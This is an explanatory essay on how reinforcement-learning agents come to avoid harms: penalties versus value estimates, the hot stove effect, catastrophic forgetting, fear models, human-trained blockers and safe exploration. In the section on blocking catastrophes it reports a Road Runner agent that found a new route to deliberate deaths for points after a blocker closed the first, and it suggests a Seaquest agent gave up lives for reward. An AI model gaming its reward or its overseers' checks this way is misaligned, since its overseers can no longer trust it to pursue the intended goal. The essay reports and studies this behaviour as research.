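# Whether an Agent's Aversions Can Be Set Directly or Must Be Learned, and How Far the Comparison with Children Holds

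## What an aversion is and how a penalty turns into one

An aversion is a lasting tendency to avoid something, such as a hot surface, a bitter taste or telling a lie. Animals show some aversions at first contact and learn others from experience, and children pick up many more from the people who raise them. The designer of an artificial agent can influence its aversions, but the extent of that influence is less clear than it seems.

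A designer who wants a household robot to keep its gripper off a stove's hotplate could "set" that aversion in several ways. She could score every contact as −10 during training. She could put a lock in the motor controller that blocks any movement toward the stove while it is on. She could load a description of the kitchen that includes the fact that hotplates ruin grippers, or she could open the robot's memory and change the numbers it uses to choose its movements. A robot with only the −10 penalty will touch the first hotplate it meets. The lock would prevent that, but it is doubtful that a robot with the lock has an aversion at all. Whether designers can set aversions directly or agents have to learn them therefore depends on what the designer sets and what kind of agent she is building. The popular idea that people could give machines values much as parents give them to children is ambiguous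 in the same way.

### Reward, value and policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which agents improve by acting and observing the results. The agent passes through a series of situations, called states. In each state it takes an action, and the training process returns a number, called the reward. A penalty is a negative reward. It is part of the training signal and can affect the agent's behaviour only after some learning or calculation.

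The agent's policy is its way of behaving: a mapping from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Most agents of this kind also keep value estimates. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onward. Later rewards usually count for less, so each further step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The quantity to predict is

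G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. A state can carry no penalty of its own and still have a very low value because of what usually comes after it. Agents that keep value estimates choose by them: they take whichever action has the highest estimate. The number that governs avoidance is therefore usually one that the designer did not write.

Even experienced practitioners confuse the reward for a move with a rating of how good the move is. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 experts to write rewards for a small grid world in which an agent must stay fed for as many of 200 steps as possible and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Of these experts, 53% wrote reward functions that failed to encode the task, because the best policy under those rewards differed significantly from what the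 expert intended. The experts typically judged each move in isolation, whereas the algorithm adds rewards up over time. For instance, if being hungry but not thirsty earns at least as much as being fed, the agent does best by going to the water and drinking until time runs out.

The minus sign doesn't carry much meaning by itself either. In a task with no end point, a designer who adds 20 to every reward turns a penalty of −10 into a reward of +10, and the best behaviour stays exactly the same. Every state's value has gone up by one and the same amount, 20/(1 − γ), which is 200 when γ is 0.9. Only the comparison with other outcomes counts. (In tasks that do end, the shift can matter, because a longer run then collects more of the bonus.)

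Researchers also disagree somewhat about what reward is to the agent that receives it. In a talk on reinforcement learning as a model of natural agents, de Font Reaulx sets out two conflicting demands on reward. It should be a signal for updating the agent that is simple enough to be innate, and it should also be what the agent tries to achieve. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* treats the updating role as the basic one. Turner argues that rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens its internal routines for recognising trash and heading toward it, but does not make reward itself the agent's goal. A reply on LessWrong, *Reward is the optimization target*, narrows the claim to say that a policy produced by current training methods need not act to maximise the reward function. This narrower claim is hard to dispute, and it is enough to distinguish a penalty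 from an aversion, because it leaves open what disposition a particular penalty will produce.

### What counts as an aversion

Most philosophical theories of desire can be adapted to cover aversion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory says that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. An aversion would then be a disposition to act so as to prevent something. Other theories explain desire in terms of pleasure and displeasure, the thing's seeming good, or the learning that the thing drives. A purely behavioural version of the action-based theory is too broad. A woman who tends to stutter does not thereby desire to stutter, and a robot that never reaches the stove because of a jammed wheel does not thereby have an aversion to it.

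A workable definition is that an aversion is a standing disposition to steer away from an outcome because of how the agent represents that outcome. "Standing" means that the disposition persists when nothing is triggering it, as a sleeping person is still averse to burns. The clause about representation rules out a robot that veers away only because its wheel is jammed. The definition covers the part of aversion that bears on behaviour and leaves out feeling, so it does not refute the pleasure-based theory, which holds that a robot without feelings has at most an imitation of an aversion.

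A constraint, by contrast, is a rule outside the agent's preferences that removes an action from its options. For example, a motor lock might keep a robot's gripper away from a hotplate. If the designer removes the lock, the robot may put its gripper on the hotplate. The agent also can't weigh a constraint against other goals. A robot with a mild aversion to heat might still reach across the stove to catch a falling pan, but a locked robot can't.

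A penalty is harder to distinguish from an aversion, because on one theory the robot has the aversion as soon as the designer writes the −10. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder hold that to desire something is to have a learning system that counts getting it as a reward, and that aversion works the same way with punishment. On this view, a robot that would register −10 on touching a hotplate is averse to touching one before it has ever encountered one. Pober (2024) argues instead, in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, that to desire something is for the learning system to predict that it will be rewarding.

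Two of Pober's characters show the difference. Marge finds the thought of frog legs disgusting, tries some out of politeness and loves them. Homer buys a chocolate bar he adored as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory implies that Marge desired frog legs all along and that Homer did not desire the chocolate, which seems backwards. Pober grants that they can reply that Marge may always have desired things that taste like chicken without knowing that frog legs do. Pober therefore bases the case on timing. A desire has to move the agent before the desired thing arrives, but the system registers received reward only after it arrives.

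The timing argument also applies to aversions, and is if anything clearer there, since avoiding a burn has to come before the burn. Arpaly and Schroeder had considered treating desires as predictions but rejected the idea because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober answers that nothing stops a desire from representing something. The objection has little force for machines anyway, because a robot's estimate of a hotplate's value can be wrong and still guide what the robot does. This makes the value estimate a better candidate for the robot's aversion than the penalty, which is one of the things that can cause the aversion.

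Felt pain is separate from all of these. In pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows damage around the brain's insular cortex, people seem to feel pain without minding it. *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988) described six such patients, whose basic senses were intact. They did not pull away from painful stimuli anywhere on the body, showed little or no emotional response, and reacted no better to threatening gestures. They also seemed unable to learn to escape or protect themselves appropriately. Nikola Grahek's book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* introduced philosophers to the condition. According to a review of it in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, such patients can still tell where a pain is and how it changes over time. Grahek took this to be pain stripped of its unpleasantness. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues instead that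 the patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity, and that their indifference to pain is one result.

The evidence that a person can feel a harm without being disposed to avoid it is thin. Some of it comes from pain asymbolia. Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, count six papers in Grahek's book, each on a small number of patients, and some of those patients denied being hurt. Two patients in a 1948 report said repeatedly that a pinprick did not hurt, even when it drew blood. Trevor Griffith and Adrian Kind argued in 2024 that such cases give no safe ground for assuming that asymbolics feel pain. Duval and Klein agree that the cases are few and ambiguous but reject that conclusion, because some patients with no language impairment do describe what they feel as pain. People on morphine also often report for a while that the pain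 is still there but no longer moves them. These reports are far more common than asymbolia, but, as Duval and Klein admit, they come from people who are very high. If Griffith and Kind are right, asymbolia alone is weak evidence for the claim, which then depends on the morphine reports. It is easier to show that avoidance can occur without feeling, because a program can avoid a harm without feeling anything.

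### A corridor that ends in fire

Suppose a robot starts in a hall. It can stay there, which earns nothing, or enter a corridor. The corridor has a single way out, into a fire, which carries a penalty of −10 and ends the run. The robot has no information about any of this. It keeps one estimate for entering the corridor and one for being in it, and both start at 0. The discount is 0.9. After each step the robot corrects its latest estimate by this rule:

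new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + discount × estimate of what comes next − old estimate)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the robot has just encountered and what it had predicted. The learning rate, here 0.5, sets how much of the gap each correction closes. Researchers call this temporal-difference learning because the correction comes from the difference between two successive predictions.

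On the first visit, the robot steps from the hall into the corridor. It gets no reward, and the corridor's estimate is 0, so the error is 0 and the estimate for entering does not change. Then it goes into the fire. The error is −10, and half of that is added to the corridor's estimate, which falls to −5. In the hall, the estimate for entering is still 0, the same as for staying put, so the robot may well walk in again.

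On the second visit the corridor's bad number reaches the hall:

- entering: 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × (−5) − 0) = −2.25
- being in the corridor: −5 + 0.5 × (−10 − (−5)) = −7.5

Further visits continue the pattern.

| Visits so far | Being in the corridor | Entering the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | −7.5 | −2.25 |
| 3 | −8.75 | −4.5 |
| 4 | −9.38 | −6.19 |
| 6 | −9.84 | −8.02 |
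| 10 | −9.99 | −8.90 |

The estimates settle where the errors vanish, at −10 for the corridor and 0.9 × (−10) = −9 for entering it.

However, a robot that always takes the best-looking option stops entering after the second visit, because staying (0) now beats entering (−2.25). Its estimate stays at −2.25, which is well short of the correct −9 but low enough to keep it out. If the only alternative to entering is a detour that the robot values at −3, it goes in a third time and turns away only once the estimate has reached −4.5. The estimate approaches −9 only if something keeps sending the robot in, such as a designer's script or the occasional random moves that most learners make to test their options.

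A learner that stops testing an option can't correct its mistakes about it. If somebody puts the fire out, the robot that always takes the best-looking option never finds out. Researchers on learning call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and never again sits on a cold one either. Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the effect can appear even when the learner doesn't avoid the option altogether. Suppose an option has an average payoff of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the early average is positive but only once more if it is negative. The learner's final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time. Early bad luck keeps a large weight because the learner gathers little evidence afterwards to dilute it. The bias goes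 away with enough samples. Ideal Bayesian learners, who allow for sample size, show no bias on average, though Denrell finds that most of them still end up too pessimistic when payoffs follow a normal distribution.

The number of burns the robot needs also depends on the learning rule. A robot that waits until the run ends and then credits each step with the whole discounted outcome would value entering at −4.5 after one visit. A robot that stores the visit and replays it many times could get close to −9 after one burn.

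The same penalty can produce different amounts of caution, depending on how the learning algorithm turns it into values. In a classic exercise, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each step carries a penalty of 1, a fall carries a penalty of 100, and the agent picks its action at random one time in ten. With Q-learning, which values each step as if the best available action will always follow, the agent settles on the short path along the edge and sometimes falls off. With Sarsa, which includes the random moves in its estimates, the agent learns the longer, safer way round.

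### Planning, and writing the number in

A robot with a model of the building doesn't need the visits. The model records where each action leads and what reward each outcome carries. If the model is correct, the robot can calculate before it leaves the hall that entering leads to the corridor and that the corridor leads to the fire, which carries a reward of −10. With one step of discounting, the value of entering is 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9. Someone still had to find out where the fire was, but it didn't have to be the robot.

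The two robots also differ in what they are averse to. If the fire moves from the corridor to a storeroom, the planner avoids the storeroom and uses the corridor as soon as its model is updated. The robot that learned from visits keeps avoiding the corridor and walks into the storeroom, because it has stored only a low value for entering the corridor, with no record that fire was the reason. By the definition above, the planner is averse to fire, while the other robot is averse only to entering the corridor.

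Rats seem capable of what the planner does. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely, and afterwards injected some of them with a drug that causes nausea, until those rats refused the pellets. When they returned the lever, disconnected so that it delivered nothing, the injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start, even though pressing it had never made them ill. The usual explanation, which not every psychologist accepts, is that the rats combined the knowledge that the lever brings pellets with the knowledge that pellets are now bad. Much longer training tends to turn such behaviour into habit, which adjusts slowly when the reward turns bad, much like the number in the first robot's table.

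When an agent plans, the difficulty shifts to its model of the world, which may be wrong. If the model omits a real fire, the planner goes there, gets burned and corrects the model. If the model includes a fire that doesn't exist, the planner stays away and the mistake can last indefinitely, so the hot stove effect can occur even where there was never any danger. In one textbook maze, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps, but a standard planning agent never took it. Its model contained no shortcut, and the more it planned, the less likely it was to wander far enough to find one.

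The designer's most direct option is to write −9 into the value table as the value of entering the corridor. The robot then stays out on its first day, without having been burned and without a model. But the learning rule keeps revising that number, as it does every other estimate. If the designer leaves the corridor's own value at 0, a single exploratory visit changes the value of entering from −9 to −9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 + 9) = −4.5, so the aversion halves even though the robot has just burned. Writing −10 for the corridor as well prevents this, provided the fire carries the penalty in training. If it carries none, the first visit halves the corridor's value to −5, the value of entering starts to move toward 0 on the second, and further visits bring both back toward 0 (agents can also forget penalties that they did learn). Many agents also have no table to write in. Backgammon has around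 10²⁰ positions, so programs that play it compute their estimates with a neural network, in which no single cell holds the value of any one position.

Whether the designer can set an aversion directly therefore depends on the design. With the robot that learns from visits, she can set the penalty, but the robot has to get burned before it develops an aversion. With the planner, a penalty and a correct map are enough to produce one. With the table, she can set the aversion itself, but she then has to make it last.

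### Four questions in one

The everyday contrast between built-in and learned aversions runs together four questions that can have unrelated answers.

The designer chose the aversion in all three designs. The robot that burned twice learned to avoid the corridor, but it didn't choose its aversion any more than the planner did, because she assigned the −10 penalty to the fire.

A robot that is burned two hundred times in a simulator before it is sold has a learned aversion to being burned, although the aversion looks to its owner as if it was built in.

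It also matters whose experience the aversion is based on. It may be based on the robot's own burns. The planner's −9 is based on the experience of whoever surveyed the building, and a number the designer guessed may not be based on anyone's experience.

Where an aversion is stored in the agent largely determines what later experience can undo. It can be in a value estimate, or in a model together with the rewards attached to it. It can also be in the policy alone, since some learning methods never estimate values. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) outlines a design that would put part of it in a hard-wired cost module that training cannot alter.

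A girl who keeps her hand off the stove because her father told her he once burned his has learned her aversion in the ordinary sense. But her father chose the aversion for her, she had it before she ever touched a hot stove, and it came from his burn. In those three ways she is more like the planner than like the robot that learned by walking into the fire.

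## Whether an agent must suffer a harm to learn to avoid it

The girl who heard about her father's burn didn't have to burn her own hand to learn to avoid fire, but the robot learned by walking into it. A common argument is that any agent like the robot must suffer a harm to learn to avoid it. Before such an agent first tries an action, its estimate contains no information about where the action leads, so nothing steers the agent away from it. If the action is disastrous, the agent can find out only by causing the disaster. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, give the example of an agent that has to drive a car off a cliff to learn not to.

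### What the argument assumes

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) give a more careful version of the argument, limited to model-free agents, which learn values or a policy but no model of how the world works. Without prior knowledge, such an agent will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and had a bad experience.

The words "or a similar one" allow for learning from smaller harms. For example, a robot that gets a small penalty for touching a warm radiator may also avoid a hotplate it has never touched if its value estimates depend on temperature, but it won't if they depend on the radiator's white paint.

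The argument does not apply to an agent with a model of the world. Saunders and colleagues point out that chemists avoid exposure to certain chemicals that no human has ever been exposed to. An agent could likewise explore safe places, build a good model from them and work out which actions would be catastrophic elsewhere. It then depends on the model being right, even about places it has never visited. An agent can also learn from accidents in a simulator, provided that the simulator includes the hazard and that what the agent learns there transfers to the real world.

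The argument that an agent must suffer a harm to learn to avoid it is strongest when a designer wants a guarantee that the agent will eventually do as well as possible in whatever environment it faces. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that agents with this guarantee have to "try everything" infinitely often. Every conceivable event then eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. These events include the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. The proof assumes that the environment never settles into giving near-maximal rewards forever, since an agent that recognised this could stop exploring.

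Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, agree that the problem is hopeless for an agent that can learn only by trying actions. Much of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that no action has irreversible effects, or that the agent resets before each episode. But they add that real-world agents don't have to rely on trial and error alone, because they can ask for help.

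### Penalties that fade

One disaster is not always enough to teach an agent to avoid an action. It may be enough for an agent that keeps its values in a table, because the value of an action stays the same until the agent takes that action again. But an agent that computes its values with a neural network can later lose what it learned.

The standard example is the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that learns by Q-learning. A DQN stores its experiences in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Early on, the buffer holds many disasters, so training keeps the estimated value of the actions that led to them low. Once the agent has learned to avoid disasters, its new experiences contain none, and the old ones drop out of the buffer. Suppose the buffer holds the last million moves and each update draws 32 of them. If the agent has a disaster every 100,000 moves, the buffer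 holds about ten, and only about one update in 3,000 includes one. After a million moves without a disaster, the buffer holds none.

As training continues, however, every change to the network's weights also shifts its estimates for situations that no longer come up. Nothing corrects those shifts, so the agent can drift back toward the disaster. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A larger penalty doesn't prevent it, because the penalty affects the network only when training includes an experience that carries it. Even a buffer that never discards anything only slows the forgetting, since the disasters become an ever smaller share of the samples. Avoidance can therefore erase an unfavorable estimate in a network, whereas a table would preserve it, as in the hot stove effect.

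*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first posted in 2016) demonstrates the problem with a very simple game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right and moves a small step left or right each turn, with some random noise. The reward for each turn equals the player's height, from 0 to 1, but going over either edge ends the run. The solution is to move left above some point and right below it. A DQN quickly learns to avoid the edges, but with more training it starts always moving right and falls off. The DQN also settled into a constant rate of failure on Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

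Saunders and colleagues found the same thing in three Atari games. For each game they chose an event to count as a catastrophe, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty for a catastrophe was larger than the total reward an agent could get in an episode. Agents that were penalized but not blocked had far fewer catastrophes than agents without any oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be heading to zero in any of the games.

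To find out why, they took an agent that had mastered Pong and counted how often it still attempted the catastrophe. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it always made the most probable move or drew its moves at random from its learned probabilities.

| Choice of moves | Still learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Yes | 0.012 |
| Most probable move | Yes | 0.079 |
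| Random draw | No | 0.003 |
| Most probable move | No | 0 |

Removing the agent's random moves did not help while it kept learning, so they can't be the main cause. After the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move still fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3. Turning learning off preserves the aversion but also stops the agent from learning anything else.

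### Learning to fear the approach

Lipton and colleagues gave the DQN a second network to carry the aversion. This "fear model" takes in a state and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely a catastrophe is within a few moves. Whenever the agent has a catastrophe, the last few states before it go into a danger buffer, and the earlier states of that episode go into a safe buffer. The number of states that count as dangerous is the fear radius. At every turn the fear model trains on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0. Catastrophes are rare enough for the danger buffer to keep them all, and they make up half of every batch however long ago they happened. (This also means that the score will usually overstate the true probability.)

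The DQN then learns from a lowered target:

target = r + max Q(next state) − λF(next state)

Here r is the reward, max Q is the estimated value of the best action in the next state, F is the fear score, and λ, the fear factor, sets the weight given to F. The formula leaves out the discount factor. In Adventure Seeker λ was 40, so a step into a state with a fear score of 0.1 carries a penalty of 4, at least as much as the player could earn in four turns.

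An agent that subtracts fear from its rewards could become too timid to do its job. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the loss when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the fear model is accurate. Suppose the best policy visits danger states with probability at most ε. The fear penalty would then lower that policy's average return by at most λε. The policy that is best with the penalty included must do at least as well as that, and its return without the penalty is at least as high. So the fearful agent's average return falls short of the best possible by at most λε.

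With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005. With λ = 40, the same ε allows a loss of 0.4 out of a possible 1, which is a weak guarantee. The bound is also weak when performing well requires staying close to danger. The paper's example is a robot barber that earns more for a closer shave. The best shave keeps the blade a few movements away from a cut, so the best policy spends much of its time in the danger zone and ε is large.

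On Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, the researchers first tried a short radius, and some agents survived for millions of moves while others kept failing. In the failing agents, the fear model reacted only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. The researchers settled on a radius of 20. In the successful agents, the fear model's score often lay between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the DQN a gradual warning. Replaying the catastrophes more often did no better than the plain DQN. The researchers concluded that the agent needs the idea of a danger zone, not only the memory of the disaster.

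The Atari results were more mixed. Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe and used a radius of 5 and λ = 0.5. Agents trained with fear earned more reward in all three games they tried. In Asteroids the agent also lost fewer lives, but in Seaquest the rate of catastrophes stayed about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the Seaquest agent may have learned to gain points by giving up lives. That is possible because the fear score enters the sum as a penalty, which enough reward can outweigh.

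With the fear model, an agent does not need to repeat a disaster to learn to avoid it, but it must still experience one first because the danger buffer starts out empty. The model also needs someone who can recognise and label a catastrophe after it happens.

### Keeping punishment apart from reward

The fear model handles bad outcomes in a separate network, and some researchers think that agents in general should learn about punishment separately. Elfwing and Seymour argued for this in *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots* (2017), which introduced an algorithm called MaxPain. Robots usually have a single controller that treats punishment as negative reward, whereas some evidence suggests that the brain has a separate system for punishment. Elfwing and Seymour asked whether a separate system benefits the learner, regardless of whether the brain has one.

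The MaxPain algorithm addresses the problem of best-case predictions, which led the Q-learning agent along the cliff edge. Suppose a robot can step onto a narrow ledge, where one move is harmless and earns 0 and the other goes over the edge and earns −10. Q-learning uses the best available next move, so stepping onto the ledge is worth 0, the same as staying on solid ground. MaxPain keeps a second estimate for punishment alone, which uses the worst available move. With a discount of 0.9, stepping onto the ledge gets a punishment value of 0.9 × (−10) = −9. The agent combines the two estimates to choose its actions. In a grid world and a version of the mountain car task (in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill), MaxPain improved early learning and made it safer.

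Ameloot (2016), in *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability*, gives another reason for not mixing rewards and punishments. Suppose that one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 5 for 800 tries, then −10 for the next 800, alternating forever. The second action is worse, averaging −2.5. But an agent that keeps learning from recent experience comes to expect 5, then −10, then 5 again, and never settles on a preference. Ameloot's alternative, A-learning, ignores rewards and permanently flags an action the first time it brings an aversive signal. It also flags actions that lead into dead ends, where every remaining action is flagged. This prevents forgetting, but the agent still has to be hurt once by each harmful action. A-learning also makes the hot stove effect permanent by design, because no later experience can remove a flag.

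Most designs let the two systems influence each other, and the balance between them matters. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which a fear system learns which places bring punishment and pushes the agent to withdraw from them, while an ordinary learner adds up rewards and punishments. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the influence of fear. In a grid world with a goal worth 1 and painful squares worth −0.1, a weight of 0.5 meant less pain over 1,000 episodes but more steps to the goal. At 0.9 the agent lost track of the goal, wandered for longer and also did badly at avoiding pain. The best compromise was a flexible weight that started high, when outcomes were uncertain, and fell as the agent learned. It was almost as safe as the fixed weight of 0.5 and much faster.

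They describe the fear memory as "un-erasable", which is true only in the sense that later rewards can't cancel it, since it records just punishment. Repeated visits without pain would still shrink it, because it follows the usual temporal-difference rule. They also tested 28 people in virtual reality, who risked pain as they decided whether to touch a jellyfish or pull back. The flexible model fitted both choices and reaction times, though the researchers present this as a basic test of the idea, not an exhaustive one.

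Keeping the systems apart brings back a version of the forgetting problem. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, develop a successor to MaxPain and note that the pain-avoiding part of the agent often dominates its behaviour, which leaves too few painful experiences to train the punishment estimate. They therefore give each learner its own replay buffer. They also let each learner's policy guide the other's. In simulated mazes, where a robot earned 5 for reaching the goal and lost 0.5 for each collision, their version had steadier collision rates than its predecessor, although it learned slightly more slowly at first. The robot still had to collide to learn. Wang and Uchibe distinguish their approach, which tries to learn from failures, from safe reinforcement learning, which tries to prevent them.

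### Blocking the action before it happens

The simplest way to prevent an agent's first catastrophe is to have a person stop it. In the main experiment of Saunders and colleagues, a human watched every frame of a slowed-down Atari game for the first 4.5 hours of training. When the agent was about to take a catastrophic action, the human substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty for the attempt. A neural network called the "Blocker" then learned to imitate the human's decisions. It took over for the rest of training and remained in place afterward.

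In Pong and Space Invaders the agents learned to play well without a single catastrophe. The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt by an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as the catastrophe, the method only reduced deaths, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. Dying at the right moment in that game makes the player repeat part of the first level, which can earn more points than moving on. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It moved along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote. The Blocker had apparently not learned to recognise this position as dangerous. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels, and the average death rate fell by a factor of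 20.

The resulting agent has both a constraint and a partial aversion. The penalties make it attempt catastrophes rarely, but it still does so about once in a hundred episodes, and the Blocker stops those attempts.

The method takes a lot of human time, which the following formula estimates:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the human had to watch for about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 catastrophes). Attempts were frequent because the agent was untrained. An agent that had already learned some caution would attempt a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would take around 110 days. Watching also takes longer when catastrophes appear only late in a game. For Montezuma's Revenge, which has many rooms and ledges, the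 estimate was at least a year. The human also has to recognise a catastrophe just before it happens, while a single different move can still prevent it. This was possible for all the catastrophes in these experiments.

More recent methods are meant to reduce the supervisor's work. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF, which treats the start of a human takeover as a negative reward. The agent learns to avoid whatever makes its supervisor step in, so nobody has to write a penalty for each harm. It learns the intended aversion only to the extent that the supervisor steps in at the right moments. The system in *UniIntervene++* uses a second learning agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control, but keeps human takeover as a backstop.

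*SafeExplorer* (2026) replaces the human with a recovery policy, a separate controller that takes over when the learner gets into trouble. With that controller's own training included, the method reduced falls during training by a factor of 21.3 for HalfCheetah (a simulated runner), 2.0 for Ant (a simulated four-legged robot) and 2.8 for Go1 (a robot dog). The recovery policy stays in place permanently, as the Blocker does, and *SafeExplorer* claims to reduce falls, not eliminate them. For cases where no fall is tolerable, it suggests offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from existing records without acting.

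### Judging imagined disasters

A person can also judge disasters that never happen. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) first train a model of how the environment behaves. Their method, ReQueST, uses that model to generate imaginary sequences of events, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A reward model learns from the labels, and the agent then uses both models to plan its actions.

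The method selects sequences that are likely to be informative. It picks those whose predicted reward is least certain and those least like earlier ones. It also picks those with the highest predicted reward, which reveal behaviour the reward model wrongly scores as good, and those with the lowest, so that the user sees plenty of unsafe cases.

In a simple navigation task, ReQueST's learned reward model detected 100% of the unsafe states, and the agent never entered one after training. Agents that could ask only about situations they had been in detected none of them and crashed 75% of the time. The comparison favours ReQueST by design, because the agent started training in the corner farthest from the trap and rarely got near it, but started the test close to it. The users were programs with access to the correct answers. The model of the environment was learned from random exploration,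 which can itself be dangerous, although Reddy and colleagues note that safe demonstrations could replace it.

Rahtz and colleagues tried that with real people. Their agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena, and in one version it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, and the researchers trained a model of the environment on the recordings. Other contractors spent 10 hours watching clips of simulated behaviour and drawing curves to rate how good each moment was, with negative values near the edge. The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average. Training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than training an ordinary reinforcement learner, and most of those events were the contractors' own mistakes. The ordinary learner received −1 for a fall, and it failed to learn the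 task when the researchers raised the penalty to −5 or −10.

They also repeated the procedure without the recordings that contained an unsafe state, and the agent was not significantly less safe. It had learned to avoid the edge from data that contained no falls, which is a clear counterexample to the claim that an agent must encounter a harm to learn to avoid it. But the people drawing the curves already knew that falling was bad and could see when the agent was getting close to the edge.

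### A parent's recordings

*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the way children and young animals learn fears from their parents. Its agent has to reach a goal along a pavement beside a road. Entering the road ends the episode without any penalty, so the agent learns nothing about the road from its own deaths. The information comes instead from 38 short "parent" sequences that approach the danger within three actions, and 38 that don't. A network with a memory compares the agent's last three views with these sequences, and the agent receives a penalty if the resemblance to the dangerous ones exceeds a threshold.

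The researchers made the sequences by steering the agent toward the road, so the "parent" is mostly a label. The agent learns from examples that someone has already sorted into dangerous and safe, whereas a monkey that picks up a fear by watching another monkey learns from the other's alarmed reaction. The researchers tested three thresholds over 1,000 episodes of at most 150 steps each.

| Version | Average episode length | Average task reward |
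|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115.1 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 60.8 | 0.000 |
| Low threshold (0.25) | 128.7 | 0.001 |
| Middle threshold (0.60) | 135.4 | 0.000 |
| High threshold (0.95) | 108.0 | 0.001 |

The agent lasted longer with fear than without it at the low and middle thresholds, but not at the high one. The improvement could have come only from the recordings. None of the versions performed the task to any useful degree, whereas an earlier method that started from a known good policy scored 0.769. The version that feared single images instead of sequences did worst. It received a small penalty nearly all the time, so its best option was to end the episode quickly by walking into the road.

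Sanchez and colleagues compare the low threshold to an anxiety disorder. In their account, an agent that reacts to the slightest resemblance becomes "traumatized", avoids anything like the road and misses the goal. They connect this with a theory that anxious people attach fear to irrelevant features of a situation. Too low a threshold could plausibly produce too much avoidance, but the results fit this account only partly. Episodes were longest at the middle threshold, and the agent found the goal more consistently with the low threshold than with the middle one.

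### Guarantees and their price

All these methods reduce harm in experiments, and some researchers have asked what can be guaranteed. Much of the field aims to limit harm rather than eliminate it. *SHAPO* (2026) defines the main objective of safe exploration as keeping total harm during training low for an agent that starts out acting at random. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) aim to keep the agent safe throughout learning. Their agent maintains several candidate models of how its environment might behave and acts only in ways that satisfy the safety constraints in all of them. Under certain regularity conditions, this works with high probability, and they tested it on real robots as well as in simulation. The agent must still be given the constraints. According to Plaut and colleagues, two of the closest earlier guarantees also rested on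 the strong assumptions that the agent knows a safe policy from the start, periodically returns to a starting point and observes how much harm its mistakes do.

Plaut and colleagues drop all three assumptions and give the agent a mentor. At each step the agent either acts or asks, and if it asks, the mentor shows what they would do. The payoff of a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of the payoffs. This standard is demanding because an agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

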